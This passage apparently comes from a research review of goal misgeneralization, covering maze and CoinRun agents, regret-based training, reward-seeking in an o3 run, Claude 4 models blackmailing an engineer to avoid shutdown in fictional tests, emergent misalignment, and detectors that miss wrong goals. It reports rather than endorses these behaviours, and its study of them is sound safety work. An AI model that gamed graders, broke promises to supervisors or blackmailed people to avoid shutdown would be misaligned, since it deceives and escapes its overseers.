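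The cheese maze provides better evidence for something like a goal. *Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network* (Mini, Grietzer and colleagues, 2023) examined an agent that Langosco and colleagues had trained with the cheese somewhere in the top right 5-by-5 region. In about 5,000 mazes where the agent had to choose between the cheese and the top right corner, it went to the cheese about 71% of the time, far more often than the usual description of this experiment suggests. A simple statistical model based on three distances, such as how far the cheese was from the point of decision, predicted the agent's choice 82% of the time. The agent was more likely to go for cheese that was close by.

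Mini and colleagues then looked inside the network and found 11 channels that tracked the position of the cheese. These were among 128 channels about halfway through the network, each a 16-by-16 grid of numbers. The researchers replaced the activity in the 11 channels with activity from another maze. If the cheese was in a different place in that maze, the agent's most likely move at the point of decision changed in 40% of cases, compared with 11% if the cheese was in the same place. Changing just one of the 32,768 numbers at this stage of the network often sent the agent towards a spot the researchers chose.

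If the agent only had a fixed habit of going to the top right, there would be no target for researchers to move. Their control was only partial, though, and moving the actual cheese had a stronger effect, so the network must have other ways of tracking the cheese. The agent seems to have had at least two goals, and the layout of the maze affected which one it pursued, so "it learned to go to the corner" is a poor description of the network, even if it is a reasonable summary of the failure.

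### Varied training and unlabeled levels

The simplest remedy is to include training situations where the proxy and the intended goal require different behavior, so that pursuing the proxy earns less reward. When Langosco and colleagues placed the coin randomly in just 2% of CoinRun training levels, the agents pursued it far more reliably in the test, and more randomization helped further. Shah and colleagues varied the coin's position only within the last 20% of each level, and their agent learned to find coins anywhere.

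Longer training episodes are sometimes enough to prevent goal misgeneralization. In another game, an agent collects apples for reward and shields for protection from monsters. An agent trained on 25-step episodes almost always had monsters around, and it kept collecting shields at the expense of apples after the monsters were gone. An agent trained on 100-step episodes experienced the period after the monsters were gone, and it switched to apples as intended.

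It is hard to know in advance which features of a training environment to vary, because countless features never change. Moving the coin is an easy idea to have after seeing the agent run past it. Shah and colleagues give the example of an assistant that learned to schedule restaurant meetings before the COVID-19 pandemic, when nobody would have thought to include a pandemic in its training.

Concept extrapolation needs examples of the new situation but no rewards for them. Armstrong and colleagues applied it to CoinRun as follows.

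1. The agent trained on ordinary levels with the coin at the end, and the algorithm saved images of moments that did and didn't bring reward.
2. The agent explored 50 new levels with the coin in random places. It received no reward there, and the algorithm recorded only the images from the first 50 steps of each.
3. The algorithm looked for different explanations of the original rewards that disagreed about the new images. It produced two, which corresponded to reaching the end of the level and getting the coin.
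4. It selected the coin as the more likely goal, and the agent trained for another 100,000 steps on the new levels with this as its reward.

The resulting agent collected 71.70% of the coins, about 12.6 percentage points more than the standard agent, and it turned back for coins that the standard agent left behind. The extra training was only a two-thousandth of the original 200 million steps, so practice alone probably doesn't explain the improvement. Choosing between the two explanations is hard because both fit every reward the agent had received. The algorithm is proprietary, so outsiders can't easily judge whether it would choose as well in another game. Still, reducing a vague worry to two explicit candidates is useful because a person could then choose between them with a single answer. Other researchers have tried agents that ask an expert for help during the game.

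### Minimax expected regret

Someone using varied training has to supply the right variation. *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2025) studies training methods that search for it. The paper calls a level "distinguishing" if an agent can pursue the proxy perfectly and still fall well short on the intended goal. Mazes with the cheese in the usual corner aren't distinguishing, but most others are.

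Standard reinforcement learning maximizes expected value, the average total reward over the training levels. Suppose a fraction α of these levels are distinguishing, and the total reward on each level is between 0 and 1. A policy that pursues the proxy gets the best possible reward on the other levels and falls short by at most 1 on each distinguishing level, so its average is at most α below the best possible. Real training only gets within some margin ε of the optimum. If α is no larger than ε, training could produce the proxy policy.

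For example, if the cheese is away from the corner in 1% of training mazes, an agent that always goes to the corner is within 0.01 of a perfect average. If the cheese is away from the corner in every maze after release, the same agent could fail almost every time. The theorem shows only that expected-value training permits this outcome. How likely it is depends on the inductive biases, which the theorem doesn't model.

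The alternative is to minimize regret, the difference between the best possible score on a level and the score that the policy gets there:

regret(π, θ) = max_π′ V(π′, θ) − V(π, θ)

where V(π, θ) is the expected reward of policy π on level θ. In minimax expected regret training, an adversary looks for the levels where the current policy has the most regret, and the policy trains on those. If the policy ignores the cheese, the adversary will choose mazes with the cheese away from the corner until the policy goes for the cheese.

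In theory, this prevents goal misgeneralization. If the policy can see the whole level, some policy plays every level perfectly and so has zero regret. A policy within ε of this optimum has a regret of at most ε on the worst mix of levels, and therefore on any mix it meets after release. This bound holds however rare the distinguishing levels were at the start. But it covers only levels that the adversary can choose, and it assumes that the reward is correct on all of them, including strange ones that the designers may never have considered.

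Abdel Sadek and colleagues tested this in three grid games. With ordinary training on a fixed mix of levels, the agent misgeneralized in the cheese-in-the-corner and keys-and-chests games until about 10% of the levels distinguished the intended goal from the proxy. In the third game, where the cheese normally sat on a dish, 1% was enough. The 2% that worked in CoinRun therefore doesn't apply to every game.

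The regret-based methods store levels on which the agent seems to have high regret and use them more often in training. In the cheese-in-the-corner game, all of them led the agent to pursue the intended goal when 1% of the levels were distinguishing. The best version also created new levels by making small edits to the stored ones, and it used a program that calculated the highest possible score on each level. It was robust in all three games at every nonzero fraction of distinguishing levels tested, down to 1 in 100,000.

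Outside simple games, nobody can calculate the highest possible score, so a practical method has to estimate it, for instance from the best score the agent has achieved on that level. In keys and chests, estimating it this way made the version with edits do worse than ordinary training. The distinguishing levels have 10 keys but only 3 chests, so the agent rarely scores well on them by chance. The estimated best score is then too low, so the regret looks small and the adversary concentrates on other levels. The methods also had no distinguishing levels to find when the training levels included none, unless the edits could create one.

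### Predicting which goal an agent learns

In *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, Brown and Young (2026) asked whether an agent's training tasks are enough to predict what it will pursue in new situations. They trained 108 agents to reach colored shapes in small mazes. Twelve agents learned to reach one object, such as a red cross, and the other 96 learned one object and then a second. They then tested each agent in 276 environments, each with a different pair of objects, and recorded which object it reached first over 100 episodes.

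They first checked whether the choices were consistent. For each agent, they used three quarters of the pairs to give every object a score, much like a chess rating. With near-ties excluded, the scores predicted the agent's choices in the remaining pairs with 89.7% accuracy. Training had not required this consistency, so the result is evidence that preferences, at least, are a useful way to describe the agents' behavior. It doesn't show whether the agents have goals or only habits, since a simple attraction to certain shapes would also produce consistent choices.

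Shape generally influenced the agents more than color, which is the opposite of how the yellow gem experiment is usually interpreted. Crosses had the strongest effect. Black had the weakest, probably because the maze walls were also black. The agents also continued to value features of their first goal after training on the second. If the two goals shared a feature, the agents came to value that feature more, and they learned to value the new feature less than they otherwise would have.

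Brown and Young explain these effects with a model they call latent policy gradients. In its simplest form, each feature has a value, and an object's value v is the sum of the values of its color and shape. If the object is the only one present, the agent reaches it with probability 1 / (1 + e^(−v)). Each stage of training raises the value of the goal object to a fixed target and divides the increase among its features. In the full model, the agent can also learn some features faster than others, and training on one feature can affect the value of another.

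Suppose the target is 1.4, every feature starts at 0, and the agent learns color and shape equally fast. Training on a red cross gives "red" and "cross" a value of 0.7 each. A red diamond is then worth 0.7 because it is red. If the second stage trains the agent on red diamonds, "red" and "diamond" split the remaining 0.7 equally, so "red" rises to 1.05 and "diamond" to 0.35. The agent now prefers a red cross, at 1.75, to the red diamond it has just trained on, at 1.4. An agent trained only on red diamonds would have valued "diamond" at 0.7 and "cross" at 0.

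To test the model, they added agents trained with a second, irrelevant object in the maze, for a total of 298 agents. With 57 parameters fitted across all of them, the model predicted the preferred object in 87.7% of clear cases. Accuracy fell to 79.0% when they excluded episodes in which the agent reached neither object. These figures come from the agents used to fit the model, but its average error was nearly the same on held-out training sequences. A version that used only the last stage of training was right in 77.3% of clear cases, so the earlier stage matters. The order of the stages seems to matter less, since a version that ignored it still reached 87.1%.

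Brown and Young trained all the agents with the same type of network and learning algorithm, using a single random seed for each. They argue that the many similar training sequences partly make up for this. But Ramanauskas and Şimşek found that the seed alone could reverse an agent's preference, so a prediction that is right for most agents with a given training history could still be wrong for the one a developer releases.

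## Whether language models keep their abilities but lose their trained goals

The maze agents had one skill and a few simple preferences. Language models have thousands of skills, and their developers also train them to be honest, refuse harmful requests and respect users' wishes. Many alignment researchers believe that under a large enough distribution shift, models will keep their skills but lose these trained values. They often summarize this as "capabilities generalize further than alignment." If they are right, capable models will normally misgeneralize their goals in unfamiliar situations, and the game experiments were small-scale examples of this.

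### Why skills might carry further

In *A central AI alignment problem*, Soares (2022) predicts that AI systems will at some point start to work very well in domains far beyond their training, including ones where they can reshape the world as humans, unlike chimpanzees, have. Soares calls this the "sharp left turn" and expects alignment to fail when it happens.

The argument, which Eliezer Yudkowsky also made in *AGI Ruin* (2022), starts from a difference in how false beliefs and wrong values get corrected. A system with a false belief about chemistry will make wrong predictions and its plans will fail, whether or not a trainer is watching, so it can learn the truth from experience almost anywhere. But a system that aims at the wrong thing can predict correctly and succeed in its plans, so experience gives it no reason to change its aim. The correction has to come from people, who can object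 only in the situations they happen to check.

*Some reasons alignment doesn't generalise well* argues that neural networks' bias towards simple solutions makes smart behavior likely to generalize, but does much less to help behavior that fits human values generalize. Errors in human feedback may widen this gap. If raters sometimes reward confident wrong answers, a skilled model can score higher by giving answers it predicts they will accept than by giving correct ones.

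A jailbreak is a prompt that gets a language model to ignore its safety training. A jailbroken model can still write programs and answer chemistry questions, so a model can lose its trained restraint and keep its skills. But jailbreaks are weak evidence about which usually fails first, because attackers search for prompts that remove the restraint and leave the skills intact, and they would discard any that did the opposite.

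### Why values might carry further

In *Alignment likely generalizes further than capabilities*, Beren Millidge (2024) argues that a language model's values are likely to carry over to new situations better than its abilities. Judging an outcome is usually easier than bringing it about. Most people can recognize a good bridge they couldn't build or object to a distant war they couldn't stop. Human writing is also full of moral judgments, so a language model learns what people value as it learns to predict text, and can extend those judgments to cases that nobody labeled. Skills are harder to extend because they have to work in detail, and each new domain brings its own facts and ways to fail. Millidge also cites the size of reward models, the networks that score a language model's answers during training, which are often much smaller than the models they help to train.

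This is a good argument that models will know what people want, but a weaker one that they will act on it. *Some reasons alignment doesn't generalise well* denies that confusion about the supervisors' wishes is the main obstacle. To separate the two positions, researchers could take a model trained with correct feedback, expose it to a distribution shift, and measure its skill, its knowledge of what its developers want, and whether it does what they want. If Soares is right, only the last will fail, whereas if Millidge is right, a model will often still aim at the right thing where it has become incompetent.

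Even that experiment would leave part of the dispute open. The sharp left turn is a jump in the system's own power, so a test on today's models under a new kind of prompt may not resemble it. *"Sharp Left Turn" discourse*, a review of both arguments, traces some of the disagreement to different assumptions about how much autonomy the AI has. People can keep correcting the values of a system they supervise closely, but a system that learns by itself for months gets feedback only from the world, which will correct its beliefs but not its values. The review's conclusion is mostly pessimistic.

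### Models that follow the grader

During reinforcement learning, an automated grader scores a language model's outputs, for instance by running unit tests on its code. A model that understands this can aim for whatever the grader will reward instead of what its developers intended, which is a proxy goal that no maze agent could represent. Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, call this reward-seeking.

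Reward-seeking is different from reward hacking, which means earning a high reward through actions the designers didn't intend. Meinke (2026), in *Alex Meinke's Shortform*, gives the example of a reward-seeking model that behaves as intended. It could rig its unit tests but doesn't, because a grader would probably notice.

The two goals usually call for the same behavior, so Højmark and colleagues gave models false beliefs that put the goals in conflict. They did this for a run of reinforcement learning that was meant to improve the capabilities of OpenAI's reasoning model o3 and included no safety training.

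1. They wrote thousands of synthetic documents, such as news articles and internal memos, describing what a grader and another authority prefer. In one set the grader rewards single quotation marks in code and OpenAI's leadership wants double ones.
2. They trained one copy of the model on these documents and another copy on documents with the preferences reversed.
3. They gave both copies the same coding tasks, without mentioning anyone's preferences, and compared the results.

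If G is the grader, D the other authority, f a feature such as single quotation marks and ¬f its opposite, the measure is

gap = rate(G wants f, D wants ¬f) − rate(G wants ¬f, D wants f)

where "rate" is how often f appears in the output. A positive gap means the model sides with the grader. Naming two authorities matters because a model that learns only what the grader likes may infer that users like it too, and comply for their sake.

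Averaged over 14 coding tests, the gap between the grader and every other authority grew across four checkpoints (versions of the model saved at different stages of the run). Gaps among the other authorities, such as between users and EU law, changed comparatively little. The growth was clear in two of the four main tests and mixed in the other two.

Højmark and colleagues then ran a similar test with honesty instead of quotation marks. The model had to promise a supervisor that it wouldn't use an editing tool it needed for the task. A late checkpoint broke the promise 87% of the time when the documents had taught it that the grader rewards finished tasks and leadership wants honesty, and 9% of the time when they had taught it the reverse. For an early checkpoint, the figures were 40% and 24%. The belief about the grader therefore multiplied the odds of a broken promise by about 68 late in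 training and by about 2 early on.

In one transcript, the late checkpoint's reasoning cited leadership's view that any broken commitment is a failure, then concluded that the grader runs unit tests. The checkpoint made the promise and broke it. It could describe what its developers wanted, as Millidge's argument predicts, but did something else. Højmark and colleagues picked this transcript for its clarity, so it shows that such reasoning occurs but not how often. Their shorter account, *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (2026), gives an example in which a user asks for a random odd number, stray metadata indicates that a grader rewards even ones, and the model answers 4.

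### How far the o3 result goes

The method passed most of its checks. Højmark and colleagues trained three copies of gpt-oss-120b, an open OpenAI model, each to please one known authority. On short Python tasks, the measure identified the right authority every time, but on three other tests, the copy trained to please users slightly favored the grader. They also tested models that Redwood Research, an AI safety organization, had trained to hack their rewards. On one style feature, the average gap in the grader's favor was 86 percentage points for the reward-hacking version of gpt-oss-120b and 33 for the original. For Kimi K2.5, another open model, the gap was 15 points for the reward-hacking version and 2 for the original.

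The o3 result partly fits the strict definition of goal misgeneralization. The model kept its capability, since it got the work done by breaking its promise. The tasks were ordinary, and the shift was in the model's beliefs about who wants what. The original feedback may not have been correct, because graders for coding tasks often have flaws that a model can exploit. The run also had no safety training, so the model had no trained honesty to lose. The late checkpoint broke its promise about as often before it saw any documents as it did after learning that the grader rewards finished tasks. The experiment is better evidence that reinforcement learning can build up a competing goal than that a shift can remove a good one.

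This result may also not hold for every model. *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?* (vigji, 2026) tried the method on Olmo 3, an open model with published checkpoints from before and after its reinforcement learning, and did not find the effect. This was one person's course project. The difference could come from how much reinforcement learning each model had, what the graders rewarded or details of the replication.

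Where reward-seeking does arise, the remedy that worked in CoinRun doesn't correct it. Moving the coin in a few training levels made running right a losing strategy. No training level does the same to reward-seeking, because a model that correctly predicts the grader gets full reward wherever there is a grader. A search for levels with high regret wouldn't find one either. A reward-seeking model behaves differently from one with the intended goal only where nobody is grading or where the grader can be fooled.

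### Training on cases and training on reasons

Anthropic's Claude 4 models are an example closer to the strict definition. In fictional tests, they sometimes blackmailed an engineer to avoid being shut down. In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) considered whether safety training had accidentally rewarded such behavior, and concluded that the behavior came mostly from a gap in what the training covered. Nearly all of the training consisted of ordinary chats, while in the tests the model worked autonomously with tools such as email. The feedback was apparently correct for the chats it covered, and after the shift from chatting to acting, the model could still read the messages, find a secret and use it.

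Kutasov and colleagues suspect that, in unfamiliar situations, a model falls back on what it learned from its original training text, including science fiction about ruthless machines. They don't think the models had learned a proxy goal from the safety training. In one test, Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved more when the AI in the scenario had a name other than Claude.

They then compared ways to fix this, using three tests that give a model an incentive to blackmail someone, sabotage research or frame someone for a crime. Sonnet 4 took the harmful action 22% of the time on average.

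| Additional training | Approximate size (tokens) | Misbehavior in the tests |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 22% |
| Similar temptations, with the model declining | 30 million | 15% |
| The same, with answers that explain the ethical reasons | 30 million | 3% |
| A larger set of these | 85 million | 1% |
| Advice to users who face ethical dilemmas | 3 million | 1% |

The 15% rate is surprising because every example showed a model resisting almost exactly the temptation in the test. Adding reasons to the examples helped far more than showing the correct action alone. Training on advice to users worked as well as training on the largest set of temptations and used about a twenty-eighth of the text, even though in the advice conversations the user faces the dilemma and the model only gives advice. Most of the benefit depended on a final step in which Claude rewrote each answer to fit its constitution,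 Anthropic's statement of how the model should behave and why. Without that step, the rate was 19%.

In a separate automated audit that covered a wider range of misbehavior, training directly on temptations didn't reduce misalignment, while the model trained on advice had the best overall score. Claude Sonnet 4.5 is a released model whose training included such temptations. Its blackmail rate was near zero, but it misbehaved in unfamiliar situations much more often than the later Claude Opus 4.5, so a developer who looked only at the blackmail test would have thought the problem was solved.

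In other experiments, Kutasov and colleagues trained models on documents about the constitution and stories about admirable AIs, very few of which resembled the tests. The best mixture cut the blackmail rate from 65% to 19%. In a separate run, the improvement from constitution documents lasted through later reinforcement learning on harmlessness tasks. They do not claim that their methods would stop a model from learning to hack its rewards in an environment that encourages it.

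These results partly support both sides. Values taught with a few million tokens of conversation carried over to autonomous work with tools, as Millidge would expect, but correct demonstrations of the behavior in question hardly carried over. How far a trained value generalizes seems to depend heavily on how developers teach it, so there may be no single answer to whether capabilities or values generalize further.

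Kutasov and colleagues caution that their successes came from particular datasets after many attempts. They ran most of the experiments on Anthropic's small and mid-sized models and have no systematic evidence about how the methods scale. They also can't rule out harmful behavior in situations their tests don't cover, and they expect that fully aligning a frontier model will take other methods as well, such as a way to keep rewards consistent with the constitution.

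### Which traits reinforcement learning spreads

A value must become dominant in training before it can persist through a distribution shift. Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), by Teun van der Weij and colleagues, introduces trait selection decomposition, a mathematical framework for the pressures that make a trait more or less common during reinforcement learning. A trait here is any measurable tendency, such as reasoning about the grader.

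A related paper, *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training* (2026), borrows the Price equation from evolutionary biology. In its simplest form, the change in a trait's average level is

Δz̄ = Cov(w, z) / w̄

where z is the trait, w is the reward that each attempt earns, w̄ is the average reward and Cov is the covariance, which is positive if attempts with more of the trait tend to earn more. For an invented example, take four equally likely attempts at a task. Two mention the grader and both succeed. Of the two that don't, one succeeds. The covariance is 0.125 and the average reward 0.75, so if attempts multiply in proportion to reward, the share that mention the grader rises by 0.17, from a half to two thirds. The reward was correct every time, and nobody rewarded talk about graders.

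*Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training* tests this on a small simulated policy where reward depends only on the quality of an action. A trait that correlated positively with quality became more common, one that correlated negatively became less common, and one that no action displayed couldn't change. The feedback is correct by construction. The simulation includes no distribution shift and doesn't test whether skills are retained, so it explains how a model might acquire a proxy but not what the model will do with it later.

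Van der Weij and colleagues' framework also predicts that, for a fixed amount of computing, more varied training favors strategies that work across many environments, such as reward-seeking. An earlier toy model, *Physics of RL*, gives the same result and shows that enough variety can make reward-seeking dominate even if it starts very rare. For example, if training covers 100 environments equally, a trick that works in only one of them is reinforced in 1% of the training, while thinking about the grader can be reinforced in all of it.

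This complicates the advice to vary the training. Kutasov and colleagues found that training in more varied safety environments made models behave better, even when the only additions were longer instructions and tools the model didn't need. Variety weakens narrow proxies such as running right, but it helps any strategy that works everywhere, including both pursuing the intended goal and seeking reward. Which gains more will depend on how common each was at the start and how often the grader is wrong.

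### Emergent misalignment

Betley, Tan and colleagues (2025), in *Emergent Misalignment*, found a much larger change in a model's values. They trained OpenAI's GPT-4o on 6,000 examples in which an assistant answers requests for code with programs that contain security flaws, without mentioning the flaws. The resulting model gave misaligned answers to about 20% of a set of selected questions unrelated to code, saying, for instance, that AIs should enslave humans. The original model gave no misaligned answers to these questions.

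Training on secure code had no such effect. Training on the same flawed programs also had no such effect when the user had asked for insecure code for a class, so the flaws alone can't be the cause. The model apparently learned that it is the kind of assistant that secretly harms its users. Zershaaneh Qureshi, introducing an interview with Owain Evans, one of the paper's researchers, describes related work on persona vectors, which are internal representations of traits such as maliciousness that researchers can strengthen or weaken. If one such representation controls bad behavior in many settings, training that strengthens it for code will also strengthen it elsewhere.

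Emergent misalignment resembles goal misgeneralization in that the model could still write fluent, coherent answers after a large shift from programming to general conversation. But the definition by Shah and colleagues requires correct feedback, and here the developers trained the model on examples of harmful behavior in one domain, which led to harmful behavior in others.

The case is still relevant to the dispute because it shows a model generalizing a value broadly from a small amount of data. Anthropic's advice experiment looks like a benign example of the same effect. Both fit Millidge's view that values are easy to extend, but this is only reassuring if the model extends the value its developers meant to teach.

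The line between good and bad training data is also less clear than the definition implies. In *Why Do Naive SFT Filters For Safety Properties Fail?*, Engels and Nanda (2026) studied traits that Google's Gemini models pick up when they learn from another model's answers. One was a tendency to blackmail in the same contrived scenario that Anthropic used. Removing examples that display an unwanted trait is often surprisingly ineffective at removing the trait. For some small sets of prompts, deleting the prompts didn't stop the blackmail, but keeping them and having a different model write the answers did. Engels and Nanda attribute the blackmail largely to unexpected transfer from the model that wrote the original answers, but they don't know which features of the data carry it. Developers who filter out every answer that looks wrong may therefore still not know whether the feedback was correct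 under the definition.

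## Whether domain limits and detectors catch a wrong goal

Developers who can't be sure what goal training has produced might hope to catch a wrong one in use with domain limits, which engineers developed for conditions such as bad weather, and detectors, which they developed for inputs such as unfamiliar images. CoinRun is a good test case because researchers understand the failure well. The agent runs to the right-hand end of the level, past any coin on the way. A useful detector would respond when a coin came into view anywhere but the end of the level, and a useful operational design domain (ODD) would exclude levels with such a coin.

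### An agent that can ask an expert

*Getting By Goal Misgeneralization With a Little Help From a Mentor* (Trinh, Nguyen and colleagues, 2024) describes experiments in which a CoinRun agent could ask for help. The researchers trained a weak agent on levels with the coin at the far right, and an expert agent on levels with the coin in random places. Each experiment ran the weak agent on 1,000 levels with random coin positions. At every time step, it could choose its own move or use the expert's. The agent earned 10 points for reaching the coin and 0 otherwise. Asking for help did not lower its score, but the researchers compared methods at equal rates of asking.

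Five methods used the weak agent's uncertainty about its next move to decide when it should ask for help. The agent's network gives each possible move a logit and a probability. Depending on the method, the agent asked when the highest probability was low, when the highest logit was low, when the move it had drawn had a low probability, when that move had a low logit, or when the entropy was high, meaning that the probability was spread widely over the moves. The thresholds came from the training levels. With a threshold at the 20th percentile, for example, the agent asked whenever its highest probability was lower than on 80% of training steps.

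Two other methods used Deep SVDD to detect unusual observations. Deep SVDD is an anomaly detector that learns to map ordinary examples close to a central point and scores a new example by its distance from that point. One method applied it to the raw game image, and the other to the features in the next-to-last layer of the agent's network.

All seven methods did better than no help. The five uncertainty measures performed about equally well, the detector on raw images did only slightly better, and the detector on the agent's features did best of the seven. But an agent that asked for help at random, with the same probability at every step, clearly beat the uncertainty measures and roughly matched the detectors.

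### Why random requests did so well

With the methods based on uncertainty, the agent mostly asked for help at the right-hand wall, after it had passed the coin. Trinh and colleagues suggest that the agent becomes unsure there because the level doesn't end with a reward as usual. If so, its uncertainty follows the proxy goal, and the agent stays confident until it reaches the wall, even when it jumps over the coin.

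An agent that asks for expert help at random starts asking at the beginning of the level. In a hypothetical example, an agent that spends 20 steps near a coin and asks at random on 10% of steps has an 88% chance of getting at least one expert move there. An agent that asks equally often, but only at the wall, gets no expert moves near the coin.

The rates of asking also suggest that the agent's uncertainty barely changed overall. The 20th-percentile threshold is set so that the agent asks on 20% of training steps. In the shifted levels, it also asked on close to 20% of steps, and the rates for the other percentiles were similarly close. The comparison isn't exact because the expert's moves affected the agent's path, but an agent that found these levels unfamiliar should have asked much more often.

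The detector that used the agent's features spread its requests over the whole level, which probably explains its better score. Trinh and colleagues found no correlation between those requests and whether a coin appeared in the middle of the level.

### What the agent's features leave out

Trinh and colleagues trained two comparison policies directly on the shifted levels to find out how much room there was for improvement. At each step, each policy chose between the weak agent's move and the expert's, and learned by reinforcement which choices led to coins. A developer normally couldn't do this, because it requires access to the conditions of use in advance. One policy received the raw image and the other only the weak agent's features. Both did far better than every other method, and even better than the expert playing alone.

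The policy given the raw image asked for help 11.4% of the time when a coin was present and 0% of the time when there was none. The policy given the agent's features asked 6.1% of the time with a coin and 13.4% without. It had learned to ask near ledges instead. Many coins in the shifted levels were on ledges, so the expert's moves there often led to a coin.

Since the two policies differed only in their input, Trinh and colleagues conclude that the weak agent's features don't represent the coin. The agent could earn every reward in training by running right and avoiding obstacles, so training didn't require it to recognize coins, much as Li and colleagues' classifier didn't have to tell cats from dogs. If the features don't represent the coin, no detector that relies on them can respond when the coin is misplaced.

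This evidence is indirect. It shows that the comparison policy didn't use the coin, but asking near ledges worked well enough that it may not have needed to. A more direct test would be to train a classifier to predict from the features whether a coin is in view. *Understanding RL Vision*, an earlier study of a different CoinRun agent, found a feature that responded to coins in the third of five convolutional layers. In one case, the network mistook a curved yellow-brown shape beside a wall for a coin, which raised the agent's estimate of its chance of success from 95% to 98%. Features in the later layers were hard to interpret. Such a network may therefore represent the coin in its middle layers but not near the end, where Trinh and colleagues looked.

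Even a detector with access to a coin feature might not react, because coins and the middle of a level are both familiar and only the combination is new. The coin also takes up very few pixels, which is how Trinh and colleagues explain the weak results of the detector on raw images.

### Asking for help in other tasks

Danesh, Trinh and colleagues (2025), in *Learning to Coordinate with Experts*, repeated the exercise on a much larger scale. They compared 23 methods in 19 environments, including grid mazes, video games and a simulated robot arm, and tested over 2,600 policies. This time they added a penalty for getting help, which they varied from zero to roughly the average reward per move. No method was best in more than 3 environments, and asking for help at random, with a well-chosen probability, again beat more sophisticated methods in several.

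Choosing how often an agent should ask for help is difficult when nobody has seen the test conditions. Danesh and colleagues simulated those conditions by treating the trained agent as the expert and a less-trained copy as the one that needs help, then picked the threshold that worked best for this pair. Methods that used this simulation performed best in 14 of the 19 environments. The simulation requires knowing roughly how badly the agent will do in the new conditions, which a developer may not know. CoinRun was one of two environments where a perfect threshold would have helped noticeably.

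Danesh and colleagues also trained comparison policies on the test conditions, and in 15 of the 19 environments these policies did better with the raw observations than without them. But in Trinh and colleagues' experiment, the anomaly detector did better with the agent's features than with raw images. The two results are compatible because a policy rewarded for collecting coins can learn which few pixels matter, while nothing in an anomaly detector's training favors those pixels over the background.

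The benchmark is only partly about wrong goals. Many of its shifts, such as larger mazes or blocks in new colors, make a task harder or change how it looks without making two goals conflict. An agent that gets lost in a larger maze is likely to be unsure of its next move, so uncertainty measures should detect these shifts more easily than a misplaced coin. Even so, random requests were hard to beat.

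### Guarantees and what they assume

An agent that asks for help too late may lose only a few points in CoinRun, but in surgery the patient could die. Plaut, Zhu and Russell (2024), in *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help*, therefore study an agent that can't recover from its worst mistakes. At each step, the agent either acts or asks a mentor, who shows what they would do. Each action has some chance of avoiding catastrophe, and the product of these chances is the probability of avoiding it throughout the run. As runs get longer, this probability should approach the mentor's, and the share of steps on which the agent asks for help should approach zero.

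The agent must be able to apply advice about one input to similar ones. The paper calls this local generalization:

|μ(x, m(x)) − μ(x, m(x′))| ≤ L‖x − x′‖

Here μ(x, a) is the chance of avoiding catastrophe by taking action a on input x, m(x) is the mentor's action on x, and L is a constant. If x and x′ are close, the mentor's action for x′ is nearly as safe on x as the mentor's action for x.

Local generalization alone isn't enough. The proof divides the inputs into many small sections, each with its own safe action, so the agent learns nothing about one section from advice about another. Suppose there are 10,000 sections, L is 1, and the agent asks for advice 1,000 times in a million steps. It gets no advice on at least 9,000 sections and has to guess there. Each wrong guess carries a risk of at most 1 in 20,000, but over a million steps the chance of getting through them all safely falls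 below 1 in 50,000.

The guarantee becomes possible if the mentor's policy also belongs to a known class that is simple enough to learn when mistakes are recoverable. The algorithm then queries the mentor at random on a small share of steps and learns from the answers, which limits the number of wrong moves. It also queries the mentor before taking an action if the current input is far from every input on which it has observed the mentor take that action, which limits the harm from each wrong move. The random queries can expose disagreements with the mentor on inputs that look familiar. Trinh and colleagues' agent used the expert's moves but didn't learn from them.

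The CoinRun agent's features violate local generalization. Let x be a moment when the coin is on a ledge above the agent, and x′ the same spot with the coin far to the right. If the features leave out the coin, the distance between x and x′ is zero, so local generalization requires the mentor's action for x′ to be just as good on x. But the mentor runs right on x′ and jumps for the coin on x. If missing the coin counts as the catastrophe, running right on x is much worse than jumping. An algorithm that measured distance in these features would not detect x as unfamiliar if it had already seen x′.

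Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues (2025), in *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help*, extend the guarantee to agents that must also earn reward where some moves can't be undone. They acknowledge that computing exact distances between situations is like having a perfect out-of-distribution (OOD) detector. They also assume that the agent observes its situation completely. Their bound on the number of requests for help grows as T^((2n+1)/(2n+2)), where T is the number of steps and n is the number of dimensions that describe a situation. Ignoring constants, the bound for a million steps is about 32,000 requests with one dimension and about 530,000 with ten.

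If no mentor is available, an agent may still be able to abstain. *Learning When Not to Learn* (Liaw and Plaut, 2025) studies a choice between a safe default worth 0 and an existing policy whose reward is at most 1 but can be arbitrarily bad. The reward changes by at most L for each unit of distance between inputs. If the policy earns 0.5 on a fully familiar input and L is 0.1, it can't do harm within a distance of 5, and at a distance of 20 it can lose at most 1.5. The algorithm can therefore experiment at moderate distances and stop wherever the evidence already shows harm. If every input is far from training, no experiment is safe and the agent can only abstain. The method needs a safe default, which a drone that has to land somewhere doesn't have. It also has the same problem with distance, because a coin that the features leave out adds nothing to the distance and the agent would carry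 on as usual.

### Writing the coin's position into an ODD

An ODD can be enforced without relying on the agent's features. Designers could permit only levels with the coin at the right-hand wall, and use separate software to check the coin's position. In those levels, running right also gets the coin, so the wrong goal would do no harm.

But a designer would write this rule only if they already suspected that the coin's position mattered. A natural list of conditions for CoinRun covers what varies between levels, such as gaps, platforms, enemies and lava. The coin's position never varied in training, so a designer could easily leave it out. The ODD would then include the levels where the agent fails, and a monitor would correctly report that the agent was inside its domain.

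A limit prevents this failure only if it excludes the situations in which the two goals lead to different behavior. The direct way to do that is to name the feature that separates those situations from the rest. A less specific limit can sometimes exclude them by luck. A rule that permitted only levels from the original generator would work without mentioning coins, as California's freeway ban did for construction zones. Outside games, there is seldom a generator that can be kept the same.

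Designers could also forbid any change in whatever was constant during training. That would rule out moving the coin, provided that somebody had recorded its position, but most things that stay constant in training don't matter. A ban on use in a pandemic would have prevented the failure of the scheduling assistant that Shah and colleagues describe. But many other bans would have looked equally relevant beforehand, and an assistant bound by all of them could hardly have operated.

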